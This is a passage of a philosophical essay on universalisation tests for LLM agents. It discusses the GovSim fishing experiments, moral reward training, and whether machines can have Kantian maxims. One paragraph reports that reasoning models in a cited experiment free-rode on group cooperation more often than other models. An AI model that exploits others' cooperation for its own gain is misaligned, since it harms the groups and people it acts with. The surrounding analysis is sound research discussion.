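Across models and scenarios, the sentence added about four months. That is a large effect, but it's hard to say how much comes from universalising, because the sentence also gives the agents the answer to a calculation. Without the sentence, GPT-4o's fishers kept the lake alive but fished too little, catching about 71 tons each over the year. With it, they caught about 117. Asking "what if everyone did that?" could discourage overfishing, but it wouldn't by itself give a cautious fisher a reason to catch more, so these agents probably used F as a target.

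Other models may have needed the reminder more than the number. Llama-3-70B was always right when asked for the largest equal catch that would keep the stock steady, but when asked only how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount in 4% of cases. Claude 3 Haiku answered the first question correctly only 9% of the time, so it probably needed the number. One could separate the two effects by giving some agents the number without mentioning everyone, and asking others the universalising question without the number.

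GovSim also differs from the hook story, where John's single hook harmed nobody. If one fisher takes 20 tons from a full lake while the others take 10, the stock next month is 80 instead of 100, so evaluating that single act is enough to detect the damage. If everyone overfishes, each agent also fails to get the good long-run income it wants. A Kantian looking for a practical contradiction would therefore object to overfishing, but so would a rule utilitarian, and so would a selfish fisher who expected the others to copy him. The experiment therefore shows that the sentence helps agents foresee a collapse, but not that they follow a moral principle.

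### Replications and later models

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the lake experiment with three runs per model. With the sentence, GPT-3.5 again lasted twelve months instead of one, and Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B lasted twelve instead of two. Two small Llama-2 models still collapsed in the first month. Of the models new to the experiment, GPT-4o-mini went from one month to twelve with the sentence, while DeepSeek-V3 lasted all twelve without it.

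DeepSeek-V3 sometimes made the universalising argument on its own. In a mixed group, after a GPT-4o-mini agent caught 20 tons, a DeepSeek-V3 agent replied that the lake would run down if they all started increasing their catches. It proposed a limit of 10 tons each, and the first agent agreed. Agents in mixed groups face the problem of partial compliance in practice and have to solve it by talking. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived for twelve months in every run. Groups with two GPT-4o-mini agents lasted about six months on average, and with three, the lake collapsed in the first month, before discussion could help. Piatti and colleagues had found a similar weakness when a deliberately greedy newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents who had already fished together for three months. The share of runs that lasted the year, averaged over the three scenarios, fell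 from 53% to 33%.

Curvo and colleagues also reversed the problem, so that housemates had to clear away rubbish before it made the house unliveable. Llama-3-8B, which sustained the lake for two months without the sentence, sustained the house for twelve. They describe the two problems as mathematically equivalent and suggest that the models, like people, work harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. If so, an agent's cooperation can depend on how a problem is described, even when the payoffs are the same.

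The newest models in that study date from 2024, and no test of the sentence on the strongest models of 2026 seems to be available. Researchers still use GovSim, but for other questions. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it with GPT-4.1 and other models to study how relationships between agents affect the group, and *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses it to study self-government. *Theory of Scene* (2026) omits the universalisation sentence on the ground that it gives agents the reasoning that a coordination method should produce. That is a fair criticism of the sentence as a test of moral reasoning, but a designer who only wants to preserve the fish stock could ignore it.

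Better reasoning may not bring more cooperation. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), which studies groups with unequal power, cites a 2025 experiment called SanctSim in which agents could pay to punish free-riders. Models designed for reasoning opted out of punishment and free-rode more often than other models. An agent that can work out what would happen if everyone free-rode can also work out that it would gain by being the only one to do so.

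### Rewards for moral behaviour

A designer can also train a model to cooperate instead of adding a sentence to its instructions. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi did this in 2024 with reinforcement learning on simple games. According to *MoralReason* (2025), they used several reward functions, including a utilitarian and a deontological one, and the trained model carried its moral framework over to similar games. *MoralReason* questions whether this shows much about general moral learning, because the test games resembled the training games and the rewards depended only on the model's choices. Its own method applies reinforcement learning to the model's reasoning as well as its choices.

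The word "deontological" can mislead, because this kind of reward penalises a certain act regardless of what would happen if everyone performed it. Suppose an agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as before, loses 2 points whenever it defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round. If the partner keeps cooperating, defection is worth 3 − 2 = 1 and cooperation is worth 2, so the agent learns not to defect. But two agents that defect from the first round onwards also obey the norm, because neither ever defects against a partner who has just cooperated, and each earns 1 per round when they could have earned 2.

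A utilitarian reward equal to the two players' total payoff would get both of them to cooperate, since cooperating raises the total by 1 whatever the other player does. But this reward doesn't universalise either, because it holds the other player's action fixed. It would leave Whiff and Poof stuck with 6 units if neither was pushing his button.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) builds universalisation into an agent. Its instructions express Alger and Weibull's formula for *homo moralis* in words, so the agent gives some weight to the payoff it would expect if both players adopted its strategy. The researchers use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of the desired answers.

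### One model, many users

The five fishers in GovSim are copies of one model, and so are the assistants that answer many thousands of people at once. If a thousand people send the same message in the same context, the model cannot tell them apart. Whatever leads it to give one of them a certain answer will tend to produce similar answers for the rest, so in effect it chooses a policy. For such a model, "what if everyone did this?" is partly a factual question about how many similar conversations there are and what happens if they all get the same reply.

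Anthropic reasons in this way in parts of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values it intends its Claude models to have. It wants Claude to withhold serious help with biological weapons "even if the relevant user is probably requesting such content for a legitimate reason", because the risk of helping a malicious person is too high. It also wants Claude to avoid even white lies, partly because Claude talks to so many people that it is "in an unusually repeated game", where a lie that seems harmless in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. Outside such areas, Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. It thinks rules make most sense where errors are very costly, where individual judgement may be unreliable, or where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment.

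Thinking about policies often leads to the same decision as thinking about one reply. Suppose 100,000 people ask a dangerous question. One would use the answer to do 10 million units of harm, and each of the others would gain 1 unit. Answering everyone is worth about −9.9 million, or −99 per reply. An agent that considers only one reply, and doesn't know who is asking, also gets an expected value of about −99. Here, thinking about policies only helps the agent avoid treating "almost certainly harmless" as "harmless".

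The two views can differ when harm has a threshold. If all hundred walkers ask the same assistant whether to cross the seeded lawn and follow its answer, always answering "yes" yields −100 and always answering "no" yields 0. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the assistant could also follow the 4% code. If its conversations shared a counter, it could follow the better rule that uses one.

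The views can also differ when a policy affects who asks. Suppose a thousand people say they are nurses and request information about medicines. Answering produces 1 unit of benefit for each of 950 of them, but the other 50 would each do 10 units of harm, so answering them all is worth 950 − 500 = +450. If people learn that claiming to be a nurse works, and a hundred more would-be misusers try it, the total becomes 950 − 1,500 = −550. Each reply would still look worthwhile if judged by the original mix of people. Harsanyi relied on the same effect when he asked how people would behave if they knew the code.

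A model's replies in different conversations resemble each other because the same trained model produces them, not because one reply causes the others. The developer who trains the model causes them all, so even an act-consequentialist should judge the developer's choice by its effects across every conversation. Within a conversation, the model is closer to Hofstadter's superrational player, except that it has much better evidence about what its other instances will do.

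### Copies with different contexts

The argument is weaker when the copies receive different information. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be more willing to give medical information if the business deploying it says that it works with intensive-care teams, and more cautious if the business says that users may be emotionally vulnerable. A reply in the first setting is therefore little evidence of how Claude would reply in the second. The relevant "everyone" includes only the conversations that the model would treat alike.

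This resembles the problem of tailored maxims, since almost any long conversation contains details that no other conversation has. If every detail counted, each reply would belong to a group of one, and the policy view would turn into act evaluation. With a model, however, researchers can test which details affect the reply by changing Karli's name or the day of the week and running the conversation again. This turns Hooker and Kim's requirement that a plan be as general as the agent's real reasons into something like an experiment, although the experiment can't show which details should affect the reply.

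Copies of a model can also come to act differently after starting from almost identical conditions. When Piatti and colleagues gave five GPT-4-turbo agents the universalisation sentence in the lake scenario, each agent ended the year with 120 tons. (The results table calls the model GPT-4, but the changes it reports match GPT-4-turbo's earlier scores.) Five Llama-3-8B agents given the same sentence had clearly unequal catches, scoring about 79 on a scale where 100 means perfect equality. Each agent had its own memories and took part in the conversation from its own position, so sharing a model did not guarantee that they would act alike.

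Even perfect copies of a model may advise too few people for their shared answer to matter. Suppose only three of the hundred walkers consult the assistant and the rest keep to the path. Answering "yes" to all three then yields +3, and the factual question gives no reason to refuse. If all hundred consult it, the same answer kills the grass. Whether the answer is right would then depend on the assistant's market share. Kant and the rule utilitarians ask about all hundred walkers, whichever assistant they use, so the factual question can replace the moral one only for a model that everyone uses.

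### Whether a machine can have a maxim

The discussion so far assumes that a moral test can judge a model's policy. Many Kantians would object that the Formula of Universal Law applies to maxims, which only free agents have. Sanwoolu accepts much of this objection. For Kant, a free agent can act independently of the causes that influence it and govern itself by a law that its own reason supplies. Sanwoolu argues that an AI system does neither, because its programming and training data determine what it does. It may follow a rule against lying, but it doesn't adopt the rule out of respect for the moral law.

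The philosopher Ryan Tonkens raised a further difficulty, which is that building a Kantian machine may itself violate Kant's ethics. The argument can take the form of a dilemma:

1. Suppose the machine is a moral agent in Kant's full sense. It is then free and rational, and the Formula of Humanity forbids anyone to treat it merely as a means.
2. Its makers build it for their own purposes and fix the principles it must follow, which seems to treat it in just that way.
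3. Suppose instead that the machine is not free. Its makers then do it no wrong, but it isn't a Kantian moral agent.

So a Kantian machine is either wrong to build or not really Kantian. The second step of this argument is the weakest. Parents who have a child partly to keep a farm going, and who teach the child principles, do not treat the child merely as a means if they also respect the child as a person, for instance by letting the child leave. A maker who gave a free machine the same respect might also avoid treating it merely as a means, but few companies would spend money on a product that was free to leave.

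Sanwoolu avoids the dilemma by accepting that the machine is not a moral agent. A child who tells the truth only because a parent demands it still does what honesty requires, without yet understanding why. Similarly, an AI system can simulate forming a maxim and testing whether it could be a universal law. The aim is to constrain the system morally without holding it morally accountable. In the University of Kansas's *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, Sanwoolu says that AI systems can imitate a moral agent, "but that doesn't necessarily make them moral agents". This position also answers critics who hold that only consequentialist standards can apply to something that isn't a moral agent.

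The reply works well for some policies. Suppose 500 people each ask the same assistant to get them one of a restaurant's twenty tables by booking before anybody else. The assistant cannot book first for all of them, and 480 will go without a table. The plan defeats its purpose when everyone adopts it, as everyone actually has here, and we can see this without deciding whether the assistant is free.

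However, the purpose in this example comes from the users. A practical contradiction needs a purpose, and if the assistant has none of its own, someone has to decide whose counts. The users want tables, the restaurant wants them full, and the developer wants customers. If the developer only wants to sell subscriptions, and people keep paying despite their poor chances of getting a table, the same booking policy involves no contradiction. In Hooker and Kim's earlier version, the programmer is the agent and has reasons for installing the rule, so the programmer's purpose is clearly the one that counts. "Everyone" then means every developer, so we have to consider what would happen if they all installed such a rule, and not just what happens when one assistant follows it for all its users.

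Sanwoolu's choice of the Formula of Universal Law also needs some defence. Kant's later formulas refer explicitly to humanity and to the will of rational beings, which makes them awkward for machines, so Sanwoolu avoids them and relies on interpreters who think that all the formulas give the same results. The programs described earlier don't support that view. Lindner and Bentzen's version of the Formula of Humanity rejects Bob's dishonest loan because it harms Alice, whatever other borrowers do, while the universal-law proofs depend on what happens to trust when everyone lies. If the formulas do agree, their agreement depends on a good deal of interpretation that nobody has yet put into a program.

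The simulation also has to start from the right maxim. In Sanwoolu's example, an agent with practical judgement has promised Toby $5,000 and starts with the maxim of always keeping promises. When the agent notices that the promise was made under duress, it revises the maxim to allow breaking such promises, and the new maxim passes. Sanwoolu sees an equivalent in the way transformers give different weights to different parts of a text. But those weights affect what a model writes next, and a word can strongly affect the next sentence without being morally important.

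Sanwoolu asked Gemini, a Google language model with no special training in Kant's test, about Harry, who baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini first proposed the maxim of using such an oven even though it wastes energy, and concluded that this could not be a universal law because resources would run out and the environment would suffer. When Sanwoolu asked for other possible maxims, Gemini suggested that Harry might be unable to afford a better oven, and its verdict became much less certain. The question did not include Harry's reason for using the oven, so Gemini supplied a motive each time, and its verdict changed with the motive.

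Gemini's first argument also isn't really Kant's. If Harry's purpose is to have bread, everyone can use an inefficient oven and still have bread, at least until the energy runs out. Gemini reached a contradiction by adding a desire to save resources for the future, which Harry may not have had. A system that reasoned like this would be under some sort of moral constraint, but its conclusions would depend mostly on its guesses about motives and consequences.
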